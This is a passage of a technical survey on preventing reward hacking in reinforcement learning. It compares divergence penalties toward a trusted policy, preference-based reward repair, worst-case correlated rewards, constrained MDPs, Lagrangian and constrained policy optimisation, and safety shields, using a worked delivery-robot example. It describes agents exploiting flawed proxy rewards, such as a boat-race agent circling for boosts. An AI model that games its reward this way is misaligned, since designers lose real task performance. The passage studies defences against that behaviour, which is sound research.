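The size of the hack's reward probably explains part of this pattern. In Rocks and Diamonds, the hack yields ten times the reward of the intended behaviour, so it would have to lie many times further from the reference for the agent to avoid it. In Absent Supervisor, the hack only shortens the path, so a small difference in divergence can be enough.

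### How much the test shows

The test favors the penalty in one respect. It sets the coefficient separately for each seed using the intended policy, which a designer doesn't have.

It is too strict in another respect, because it ranks three finished policies and trains none under the penalty. Penalised training usually ends in a compromise between the reference and the unpenalised optimum, which could improve on the reference even when the fully trained intended policy loses the ranking. Penalised training did improve on the reference in Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato gridworld, although that reference already did most of what they wanted.

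The results also depend on details of the calculation. In Box Moving with chi-squared divergence, switching from softmax to epsilon-greedy policies raises the success rate from zero to 60%. Opryshko and colleagues estimate occupancy measures from 1,000 runs per policy. Without smoothing, the estimated divergence is infinite if the intended policy's runs include a state-action pair missing from the reference policy's runs, and no coefficient can then work. The researchers don't mention smoothing in their description of the test, and they did not repeat the test on their larger robot simulations.

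The test supports the paper's own method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), which checks new experiences before the agent learns from them. When an observed reward differs from the prediction of a learned reward model, MCVL trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It then estimates each copy's return using the current reward model and value function, and discards the experience if including it lowers the estimate. Across the four gridworlds and three robot simulations, MCVL performed about as well as training on the true reward. In the robot simulations, the checks made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

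MCVL does not need a reference policy, but it needs initial data that contains no hacking. The data came from safe versions of the gridworlds and, in the robot simulations, from random actions that were unlikely to trigger the hack. Without such data, MCVL did no better than an ordinary agent in Box Moving. The data alone may account for much of MCVL's success. When Opryshko and colleagues trained a reward model on it, froze the model and let an agent learn from its predictions without any checks, the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed in Absent Supervisor, the one gridworld where softmax policies could always incur a penalty.

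The same safe data can thus provide both a reference policy and a reward model. The penalty uses the data to limit where the agent goes, while the reward model uses it to evaluate behaviour that the reference policy never produced. Using a reward model allows larger improvements, but it fails if the model has already learned the flaw. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat race in which the agent circles to collect boosts instead of finishing. If the model had learned from the initial data to reward boosts, MCVL would accept this behaviour.

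### Repairing the reward

If the reference policy is poor, a large coefficient keeps the agent close to poor behaviour, and a small one lets it exploit the proxy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) therefore correct the reward instead of restricting the agent. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), works in rounds.

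1. Train a policy on the proxy reward plus the current correction, which starts at zero.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy, and ask which run in each pair is better.
3. Fit a new correction to all the answers so far, and return to step 1.

A preference between two runs can usually be explained either by a higher reward for the better run or by a lower reward for the worse one. PBRR favours the second explanation by keeping its correction to the proxy reward close to zero on the better run. If the original proxy already ranks the pair correctly, PBRR keeps the correction close to zero on both runs. Without these two regularization terms, the correction in a tomato gridworld gave high rewards to whatever the reference policy did, and the agent stopped exploring the rest of the grid.

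For the delivery robot, subtracting 5 at the foot of the stairs would repair the reward completely. A robot trained on the repaired reward takes the detour on every trip and earns an average true reward of 0.300, compared with 0.289 under the chi-squared penalty.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in the traffic, epidemic, glucose and tomato environments, mostly with weaker reference policies than earlier work had used. The traffic and glucose references were trained to imitate only a few demonstrations, and the tomato reference had learned to water only some of the tomatoes. The epidemic reference was the one that Laidlaw and colleagues had used.

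One baseline was a policy trained on the unrepaired proxy with a divergence penalty. To make this baseline as strong as possible, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the true reward to choose the divergence and coefficient, which no designer could do in practice. They tried 28 combinations in each environment except the epidemic, where they used the best setting from the earlier work. They selected KL in traffic and glucose, although chi-squared had done slightly better with the stronger references. In traffic, they selected the largest KL coefficient they tried, so a stronger penalty might have helped there.

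PBRR achieved a higher true reward than this baseline. In every environment except traffic, it beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round. After the first round, no alternative beat it in any environment. These results are averages over three random seeds.

However, PBRR received between 361 and 6,241 preferences per round, depending on the environment, while the penalised baseline received none. Another baseline offers a fairer comparison because it also learned a correction from comparisons with the reference policy, but trained each new policy with a divergence penalty. Even when this baseline fitted the correction in the same way as PBRR, it used the preferences less efficiently than PBRR in every environment except traffic. When the reward is being repaired, the penalty seems to slow learning more than it helps.

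PBRR also matched or beat the baselines when the reference was a randomly initialised policy. Staying close to such a policy would be pointless, but comparisons with it can still show which behaviour is worse.

PBRR has a theoretical guarantee similar to the one for the chi-squared penalty. If the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people compare every pair of possible runs without error, and that they judge a run by how much worse its actions were than the best ones available. In the experiments, a program generated noisy preferences from the true reward, so the results do not show whether people could reliably compare runs of hundreds of steps.

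Training on a repaired reward for longer than PBRR did during the repair can also make the policy worse, as it eventually did in the glucose simulator. The first policy learns from the unrepaired proxy, so the method usually has to produce the harmful behaviour before anyone can mark it as worse. The delivery robot would repeatedly fall down the stairs in the first round, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

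### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng keep the penalty but derive it from a worst case. They consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the agent to maximize its reward under the worst of them.

As in the previous section, let $\tilde Z$ be the standardised proxy reward, and let $a$ be its average under the new policy, which is the proxy improvement in standard deviations. Any standardised true reward with the required correlation has the form

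$$Z=r\tilde Z+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,W,$$

where $W$ has mean zero and variance one under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with $\tilde Z$. The first term contributes $ra$ to the true improvement. The second can do harm only through the part of the policy's shift that doesn't affect the proxy, and the size of that part is $\sqrt{\chi^2-a^2}$. The worst possible change in true reward, in standard deviations, is therefore

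$$ra-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-a^2}.$$

The earlier bound subtracts a term based on the entire chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, so it counts even the part of the shift that raises the proxy as a possible source of loss. Excluding that part raises the largest guaranteed improvement from 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations when the correlation is 0.8 and $\chi^2$ is 1.

Both bounds are positive exactly when $a>\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so the same policies count as safe improvements under each. The bounds differ in how much improvement they guarantee and how they rank policies. If the delivery robot's reference policy takes the short route on one trip in ten, always taking that route could lower true reward by up to 1.2 standard deviations under the new bound and 1.6 under the old one, while the actual loss is 0.2. The reference policy ranks highest under both bounds.

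The next table compares the new method, Max-Min, with ORPO, the chi-squared method of Laidlaw and colleagues. Each result is an average over five seeds. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations, with the reference policy scoring zero. Glucose rewards are in thousands.

| | True reward: reference | ORPO | Max-Min | Worst case: ORPO | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
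| Epidemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-Min improved the worst case in every environment, though only slightly in the gridworld. The gridworld figures exclude state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits. ORPO earned more true reward in traffic, the gridworld and the language model task, and less in the other two environments. ORPO had an advantage in this comparison because Liu, Sun and Zheng chose its coefficient using the true reward. They chose the correlation for Max-Min using its worst-case return, which a designer can estimate from the proxy alone.

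Every worst-case value in the table is negative, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement over the reference policy. A perfect optimiser could always score zero by keeping the reference policy, so training did not solve the stated problem. Max-Min still raised the true reward in all five environments, because the actual reward was far less adverse than the worst one that the correlation allows.

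The enormous losses in traffic and the epidemic come from rewards that are allowed in theory but hardly plausible. To exclude them, Liu, Sun and Zheng also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. With only the proxy's features, the version's worst case was positive, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the epidemic. With the true reward's features, which include commute time in traffic and political cost in the epidemic, it fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee of improvement therefore disappeared when the proxy left out something that matters, which is what causes reward hacking in these simulators.

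Another experiment tested whether ORPO's weakness came from its discriminator, which received only a few training updates per round. Extra training roughly halved the time the traffic agent spent in state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits. The true reward fell from −666 to −799 in traffic and from 9.10 to 7.96 in the gridworld, but rose slightly in glucose and clearly in the epidemic. Enforcing the penalty more accurately can thus prevent useful changes along with risky ones.

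Choosing a coefficient remains difficult with both methods. In the gridworld, Liu, Sun and Zheng ran ORPO with the coefficients the theory recommends for correlations from 0.1 to 0.9. All nine policies scored below 1, compared with 5.96 for the reference, even though a penalty that strong should have kept the agent near the reference. In traffic, Max-Min beat the reference at assumed correlations of 0.3 and 0.4 but not at 0.1, 0.2 or any value from 0.5 to 0.8.

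### When closeness to a trusted policy helps

Staying close to a reference policy helps most when that policy already does some of what the designer wants and very little of what the designer fears. The lift example shows why the first condition matters, since having the reference policy use the lift on 10% of trips instead of 1% was enough to separate the good policy from the hack. The most cautious available policy may therefore be a poor reference. A policy that regularly tries several alternatives gives the agent more room to improve, provided someone has checked that they are harmless.

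The improvement also has to raise the proxy reward, and the robot's detour does not raise it. In such cases no coefficient helps, and the designer needs new information about the true reward, such as the preferences that PBRR collects. In that setting the reference policy is more useful as a point of comparison than as something to stay close to.

A penalty may still be useful while that information is being collected. Combining a penalty with a learned correction used preferences less efficiently than PBRR, but it kept the early policies closer to trusted behaviour. For a robot that has to learn beside a real stairwell, slower learning could be acceptable in exchange for fewer falls.

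## The same requirement as a constrained Markov decision process

Staying close to a trusted policy offers some protection against harms nobody has listed. In the stairwell example, however, the designer knows exactly which event to prevent, so a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) can limit that event alone, without a target distribution or a reference policy.

### A budget on an expected cost

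A CMDP adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a budget $b$ to an ordinary MDP. In terms of the occupancy measure, the agent has to solve

$$\max_{\mu}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le b,$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the measures that policies can produce. A designer can also use several costs, each with its own budget. Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, and Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed a widely used algorithm for neural network policies. When the transition probabilities are known and the states are few, linear programming finds the best policy directly, because reward and cost are both linear in $\mu$.

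The budget above applies to a share of time, whereas Achiam and colleagues limit the expected discounted total, which is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Because the cost is linear, the measures with a cost of exactly $b$ form a plane, and the budget removes everything on one side of it from the polytope of reachable measures. A divergence limit instead keeps the measures in a region around the target. The boundary of this region is curved for KL and chi-squared, and consists of many flat pieces for total variation.

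For the delivery robot, let the cost be 1 for each step at F and the budget be 1% of all steps. This matches the earlier ceiling of 0.01 on F, so the best policy again has $p=0.202$ and an average reward of 0.327. If the designer instead sets a total variation limit of 1% around the robot that always takes the detour, which spends half its time at D and half at T, the largest allowed $p$ is 0.018. The reward is then 0.302, barely above the 0.300 for never using the ledge. The total variation limit is stricter because it counts the ten steps on the ledge that accompany each step at F, as well as the step at F itself.

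A total variation limit of 11% would therefore allow the same policies as the budget, but only while the robot falls on one in ten trips to the ledge. The next table shows what happens if the designer keeps both limits and retrains the robot after the fall rate changes.

| Falls per trip to the ledge | Budget of 1% on F: best $p$ | Time at F | Total variation of 11%: best $p$ | Time at F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
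| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.218 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.202 | 1.0% | 0.202 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 5 | 0.101 | 1.0% | 0.187 | 1.8% |

If a new railing makes the ledge safer, the robot can use the ledge on every trip under the budget, but its behaviour hardly changes under the divergence limit. If the ledge becomes more slippery, the robot uses it half as often under the budget, while under the divergence limit its time at the foot of the stairs can nearly double.

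### A divergence limit as many budgets

The two kinds of limit are more closely related than this comparison suggests. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, treat both as cases of one problem using convex duality. A smooth convex function is, at every point, the highest of all the planes that lie below it. For a divergence, this means

$$\mathrm{Div}(d,q)=\max_{y}\Bigl[\sum_s y(s)\,d(s)-\mathrm{Div}^*(y)\Bigr],$$

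where $y$ assigns a number to each state and $\mathrm{Div}^*(y)$, the Fenchel conjugate, is the offset at which the plane just touches the divergence. The divergence is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when every term in the maximum is, so the limit is equivalent to

$$\sum_s y(s)\,d(s)\;\le\;\varepsilon+\mathrm{Div}^*(y)\quad\text{for every } y.$$

Each $y$ gives one CMDP constraint, in which $y(s)$ is the cost of a step in state $s$ and the right side is the budget. A divergence limit therefore imposes infinitely many such constraints, although some may be redundant.

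For KL, the conjugate is $\log\sum_s q(s)e^{y(s)}$. Consider the budgets that charge $k$ for a step at F and nothing elsewhere, and let $v$ be F's target share. They require

$$k\,d(F)\le\varepsilon+\log\bigl(1-v+v\,e^{k}\bigr)\quad\text{for every } k.$$

If $v=0$, the logarithm is zero and $d(F)\le\varepsilon/k$ for every positive $k$. So $d(F)$ must be zero, which means a finite KL limit can rule out falls completely. If $v=0.001$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the tightest of these budgets has $k\approx3.65$ and gives the 3.7% bound from the section on guarantees.

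For total variation, a finite list of budgets is enough, with one budget for each set of states. The share of time spent in the set may exceed the target's share by at most $\varepsilon$. Four states give 14 budgets, leaving out the empty set and the set of all four. In the example with a limit of 1%, the binding budget is the one on the ledge and the foot of the stairs together. The budget on F alone does not bind, because the robot uses only 0.09% of the 1% it allows.

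Because the list covers every set of states, it also covers dangers the designer never thought of. This is the main advantage of a divergence limit over a single budget, but the same coverage also restricts harmless time at the ledge.

When the KL or chi-squared constraint binds at the best policy, one of the budgets touches the constraint's boundary at that policy's state distribution. The costs in this budget are the charges $g(s)$ from the section on policy optimisation, up to a constant. The policy is also optimal under this budget alone, but a designer would have to solve the original problem to find the costs.

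Penalties have a similar interpretation. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the total variation from the reward is the same as letting an adversary choose the worst charges for the agent's policy, where no two states' charges can differ by more than $\lambda$ and the charges must average zero under the target. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that when the adversary chooses from a convex and compact set of rewards, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, even among policies that depend on the full history. Memory therefore doesn't help with this objective, unlike with the single-run objectives that Mutti and colleagues studied.

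A single cost budget is one-sided, like a ceiling on one state, so it can never exclude a policy for falling too rarely.

### Learning the price of a violation

Lagrangian training is the usual way to meet a budget. It subtracts $\lambda c(s,a)$ from the reward and learns $\lambda$, as described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It works like Qin and colleagues' density method with a single multiplier, so the policy can also jump between extremes. According to *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), adding a strictly convex regulariser makes a CMDP equivalent to an unconstrained problem with a modified reward, which is why a small entropy bonus stopped the jumping earlier.

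The multiplier can jump too. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the exact best response to a fixed policy is the largest allowed multiplier if the policy is over budget and zero if it is under budget. Their method replaces the linear objective for the multiplier with one that avoids these jumps, and its policies met their average-cost budgets in all six test settings.

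Other methods borrow from control engineering. The ordinary update adds up past violations, so it reacts late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added terms for the current violation and its rate of change, as in the PID controllers that regulate industrial equipment. According to *CSPO* (2026), this method also divides the objective by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't cause huge policy updates, and it makes training smoother but adds more settings to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating outside disturbances to the cost and correcting for them. The paper reports less oscillation, but only in simulation.

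In a CMDP, the designer supplies the costs, leaving only the multiplier to learn. A divergence limit makes training harder because the costs are also unknown. Zahavy and colleagues extend their method to convex constraints by learning a cost for each state-action pair along with the multiplier.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Lagrangian training is meant to meet the budget by the end of training, but a robot that learns in a real building should also meet it while it learns. Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimisation (CPO) calculates a new multiplier for every update instead of adjusting the previous one.

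Each CPO update chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within budget and whose action probabilities have an average KL divergence of at most $\delta$ from the current policy's. The KL limit is needed because the reward and cost estimates use states that the current policy visited, and they become unreliable if the new policy visits very different ones. For large networks, CPO solves a simplified version of this problem that uses linear approximations of the reward and cost. If approximation errors take the policy so far over budget that no update within the KL limit can correct it, the next update only reduces the cost.

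The paper proves that an exact update satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\le b+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $J_C$ is the expected discounted total cost. The quantity $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then returning to the old one. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the possible excess is $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a total cost above 100, so the guarantee says nothing unless $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.07. The bound is this loose for the same reason that action penalties are weak over long horizons.

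In practice, CPO did much better than the bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated point, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone. The point and the ant also had to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the constrained cost close to its limit for most of training, while a Lagrangian method with the same kind of policy update often exceeded the limit or stayed too far below it. In one task, the ant's cost jumped when it learned to run, because the Lagrangian method's multiplier rose too slowly. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept the point agent within its limit, but could substantially reduce its reward.

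They also tried fixed penalties. The ant in the circle task incurred enormous costs with a coefficient of 1, and with 5 it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward. The acceptable range for a fixed penalty can thus be very narrow, as with the robot's penalty on total variation. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) later introduced PCPO, whose projection step ensures that every update has a solution.

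To leave a safety margin, CPO can increase the cost by the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps. For the delivery robot, a one-step version would add 0.1 to the cost for each step on the ledge. A divergence also penalizes time on the ledge, but in proportion to how unusual that time is under the target rather than to the risk of a fall.

### Why agents spend the whole budget

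Wolf and colleagues trained agents on a cart and pole, and the agents' costs rose to the limit late in training. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an optimal agent's cost must equal the limit whenever every policy that maximises reward without the limit would exceed it.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose the best policy within the budget does not use all of it. Any policy that maximises reward without the budget must earn more and exceed the budget. The polytope is convex, so some policy produces any given mixture of the two policies' occupancy measures. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so a mixture with a small enough share of the second policy stays within the budget and still earns more than the first. This contradicts the assumption that the first policy was the best.

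Without a budget, the robot would spend 4.8% of its time at F, so under a budget of 1% the best policy spends exactly 1% there.

The argument extends to divergence limits, because the divergence of a mixture is at most the weighted average of its two components' divergences. The argument fails only if the reward-maximising policy has an infinite divergence. For example, under a KL limit with a target of half D and half T, the robot never goes to the ledge and leaves the whole allowance unused.

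The theorem covers all policies that depend only on the current state, in problems with finitely many states and actions. It also applies to neural networks if they can represent an optimal policy, but training may still stop at a worse one.

Fan and colleagues use the result to design an algorithm. One part of each update raises the reward without changing the cost, to a first approximation, and the other moves the cost towards the budget, whether it is above or below. They tested the algorithm on one navigation task, where it earned more reward than two existing methods, whose costs stayed well below the budget. They don't claim that this would hold in general.

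The second part is risky when the budget does not bind. Suppose the detour's reward is 0.95 instead of 0.6, so the robot gets the most reward by never using the ledge. The exact version of the update would still raise the time at F to 1%, lowering the average reward from 0.475 to 0.465 and causing falls for no benefit. A designer should use this method only after checking that the best unconstrained policy exceeds the budget.

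### Rare disasters and single steps

An expected cost treats ten small accidents like one that is ten times as bad. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with measures that give more weight to bad outcomes. Its main example is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share $\beta$ of outcomes. The paper applies these measures to the occupancy measure, so each outcome is the cost of a single step. Suppose one robot slips on 10% of its steps, at a cost of 1 each time, and another falls on 1% of its steps, at a cost of 10. Both have an average cost of 0.1 per step, but over the worst 5% of steps the average is 1 for the first robot and 2 for the second.

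When every harmful step has the same cost, a CVaR limit only rescales the budget. If a step at F costs 1 and all others cost 0, the CVaR at 5% is 20 times the share of time at F, up to a maximum of 1, so a CVaR limit of 0.2 is equivalent to the old budget of 1%. The CVaR limit also doesn't limit how bad a whole shift can be.

A CVaR limit on a cost $c$ requires

$$t+\frac1\beta\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\max\bigl(0,\,c(s,a)-t\bigr)\le b\quad\text{for at least one threshold } t.$$

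For a fixed $t$, this is an ordinary cost budget, so existing algorithms can handle it. A divergence limit requires the agent to meet every budget in a family, but a CVaR limit requires it to meet only one, so the set of measures that a CVaR limit allows may not be convex. The paper therefore needs an additional assumption to prove that its Lagrangian method solves the original problem.

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses safety at single steps. It adds the highest cost so far in the run to the state, and counts only the amount by which a step's cost exceeds that record. These amounts add up to the highest cost of the run, and the constraint limits its expected value. For the delivery robot, the highest cost in a shift is 1 if the robot falls and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of a fall. The record plays the same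 role as the flag that switched on at the first fall, and the designer can set the limit directly as a probability.

This still limits an average over runs. The paper notes that no method can guarantee safety at every step of training without knowing beforehand how the environment responds to actions.

### Staying within budget while learning

With some prior knowledge, an agent can keep its expected cost within the limits from the start of training. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows one policy that stays strictly below every limit, and knows its costs. Their algorithm estimates rewards optimistically, so that the agent explores, and estimates costs pessimistically. With high probability, every policy it runs during training meets the limits, whether they apply to the total cost of an episode or to the expected cost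 at particular steps. The gap to the best safe policy shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes.

The delivery robot has such a policy, since the detour never leads to a fall. If it assumed at first that every trip to the ledge ends in a fall, a budget of 1% would let it take the short route on 2% of trips. As it learned that only one in ten of these trips to the ledge does, it could gradually raise that share to 20%. The robot would still fall during training, because "zero violation" means only that the expected cost of each policy is within budget.

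If the designer knows a safe policy but not its costs, the algorithm can estimate the costs cautiously and still guarantee zero violation. Without a known safe policy, the algorithm must first find one, and the guarantee weakens to a constant bound on the total violation.

### Choosing between a cost and a distribution

To limit falls with a CMDP, the designer has to identify F as harmful and choose a budget. A divergence constraint requires the designer to choose four target shares, a divergence, the order of its arguments and a limit. The Wasserstein distance also requires distances between states.

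That extra work is worthwhile when the requirement concerns the distribution as a whole. A patrol robot that should divide its time evenly between corridors needs both lower and upper limits on each corridor, and a single divergence expresses them together. If many robots share the ledge, the harm from adding one more may depend on how many are already there. A convex function of the state distribution can represent this dependence, but a fixed cost per step cannot. A divergence is also useful when the policy must resemble a trusted one. A cost budget is better for a harm that the designer can name and the robot can detect, because it leaves all other behaviour free.

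Budgets and divergence limits on the original states both average over time and runs, so neither can require a brake check before each trip to the ledge. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares seventeen ways of specifying what an agent should do and finds significant gaps in what all the practical ones can express.

A designer can also combine a cost budget with a divergence penalty, as researchers do when an agent has to learn from a fixed record of past behaviour. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) study this combination in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where the penalty is on the f-divergence between the agent's occupancy measure and the recorded one. The budget limits the known harm, and the penalty keeps the agent near situations that the data cover.

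Their results also show how much both limits depend on a correct estimate of the state distribution. A popular way of stabilising such methods corrects the data for the new policy's actions but not for the states these actions lead to. When Kim and colleagues used it with a budget, the agent completely failed to meet the limit. The robot example shows why. If the data come from a robot that takes the short route on one trip in ten, 0.5% of the recorded steps are at F, the foot of the stairs. The robot has no choice of action at F, so the correction leaves that figure at 0.5% even for a new policy that always takes the short route. That policy appears to meet a budget of 1%, but it would spend 4.8% of its time at F. Kim and colleagues solve this by estimating the change in the state distribution in a separate step.

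## The same requirement enforced by a shield

Cost budgets and divergence limits apply to a policy's average behavior. A shield checks each action before the agent takes it, so it can stop the robot at the depot on a particular trip. Researchers in formal verification first attached shields to hardware and software, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning.

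### How to build a shield

The designer first writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". The operator $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step", so the rule against falling is $\mathbf{G}\,\neg F$. Every violation of the rule must be detectable after finitely many steps. An algorithm then turns the rule into an automaton, a small machine that tracks the run and enters an error state when the run breaks the rule. The automaton also serves as the shield's memory. To enforce "check the brakes at the depot before each trip to the ledge", it only needs to record whether the robot has checked them since its last trip.

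The designer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse model of what can happen after each action. It needs no probabilities and can omit anything irrelevant to the rule, but it has to include every relevant outcome that the real environment can produce.

The rule and the abstraction define a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment determines their outcomes. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does. An algorithm finds this region by starting with all states that don't break the rule and repeatedly removing any state where every available action could lead outside the remaining set, until there are no more to remove. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region.

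For the delivery robot, the shield first rules out F, which breaks the rule. It then rules out the ledge, because the robot has no choice there and might fall. The depot and the detour remain, since the robot can alternate between them forever. The shield therefore blocks the short route, and would do so even if the robot fell on only one trip in a million. Blocking the route gives $p=0$ and an average reward of 0.300.

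Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank to show how a shield accounts for the later effects of an action. The level must stay below 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

The shield provably enforces the rule while interfering as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The proof assumes that the abstraction is correct. If the robot could also fall on the detour and the designer had left this out of the abstraction, the shield would allow the detour and the guarantee would no longer hold.

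A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's unsafe choices with safe ones. Replacement also works with an agent that has finished training. But an agent that trains with replacement may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

### A grid world with bombs

In one experiment, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a 9 by 9 grid in a fixed order. It was not allowed to hit a wall or stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. A limit on the state distribution cannot express the bomb rule, because the distribution does not record how long each stay lasts.

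Alshiekh and colleagues compared a shielded Q-learning agent with two unshielded ones, one of which received large penalties for unsafe actions. Computing the shield took two seconds. Only the unshielded agents ever had negative rewards. The agent with large penalties was also the only one that did not reach the maximum reward.

The shielded agent learned faster, partly because it ranked three actions at each step and the shield picked the first safe one. When the shield rejected an action, the agent could update its estimates for several actions at once, so the faster learning doesn't show that blocking actions alone helps. The abstraction also matched the grid exactly, so the experiment doesn't show how well the shield would work with a flawed model.

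### Shields that tolerate some risk

Blocking every action that carries any risk can leave an agent with little to do. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the agent could still stay safe with high enough probability afterwards. In the version that Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use, action $a$ in state $s$ has to satisfy

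$$\max_\pi\,\Pr(\text{no unsafe state within } h \text{ steps}\mid s,a)\;\ge\;1-\theta.$$

Here $h$ is the lookahead and $\theta$ is the tolerated risk. If no action passes, the shield allows the actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

The short route has a 10% risk of a fall, even if the robot takes only detours afterwards. A shield with $\theta=5\%$ therefore blocks it on every trip. A shield with $\theta=10\%$ allows it on every trip, and the robot always takes it because it gives more reward. Unlike a limit on an average, this kind of shield never allows the short route on only some trips, because it tests each action separately and keeps no record of the risks the robot has already taken.

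Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that an earlier probabilistic shield, which Jansen and colleagues proposed in 2020, has no formal guarantee and can violate the safety requirement in practice. Their own shield limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state by adding a remaining risk budget $b$ to the state. At each step, the agent chooses a probability $x_a$ for each action and a new budget $b(s')$ for each possible next state, such that

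$$\sum_a x_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s')\;\le\;b(s).$$

A state's budget can't be smaller than the lowest risk achievable from that state, so the budget at F is always 1. Suppose the delivery robot starts a shift with a budget of 1%. It can take the short route once with probability 0.1, which uses the whole budget because $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. It can also spread the risk over the shift by taking the short route on about one trip in 490.

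| Limit | Best $p$ | Average reward | Shifts with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield, at most 5% risk per trip | 0 | 0.300 | 0% |
| Shield, budget of 1% per shift, spread evenly | 0.002 | 0.300 | 1% |
| Cost budget, at most 1% of steps at F | 0.202 | 0.327 | 63% |
| Shield, at most 10% risk per trip | 1 | 0.429 | 99.4% |

A risk budget covers only the first fall. Once the robot has fallen, its budget is 1, so the shield allows the short route for the rest of the shift. A designer who wants to prevent later falls has to add a rule about them.

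### When the probabilities are unknown

Both kinds of probabilistic shield need transition probabilities, which a designer rarely knows exactly. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate them from a simulator, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. They calculate an interval for each probability, with 95% confidence that all the intervals contain the true values, and build a risk-budget shield for the worst probabilities within those intervals.

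They compared this worst-case shield with one that treats the observed frequencies as exact, on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. With small and moderate samples, the shield based on observed frequencies often missed the required safety level. The worst-case shield met it whenever they could construct one, but earned less reward when data were scarce. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each safety figure comes from 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three seeds, which is too few to confirm a small risk. Their proof that the worst-case shield is safe whenever the intervals contain the true probabilities is stronger evidence.

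Suppose a new railing cuts the delivery robot's risk of falling to 1% per trip, and the designer tolerates 5%. With this type of interval at 95% confidence, the upper end drops below 5% only after 72 trips without a fall. A robot with a true risk of 1% has about an even chance of completing 72 trips without falling. But a shield that blocks the short route prevents the trips that would show the route is safe.

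Brorholt and colleagues describe this problem and accept some risk to solve it. They assume the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent counts transitions as it trains, and they update the shield every 1,000 episodes. On 5% of steps, the agent picks at random from all actions, including those the shield would block. At that rate, the delivery robot would take the short route on 2.5% of trips and fall in about 12% of shifts, even under a shield that forbids that route.

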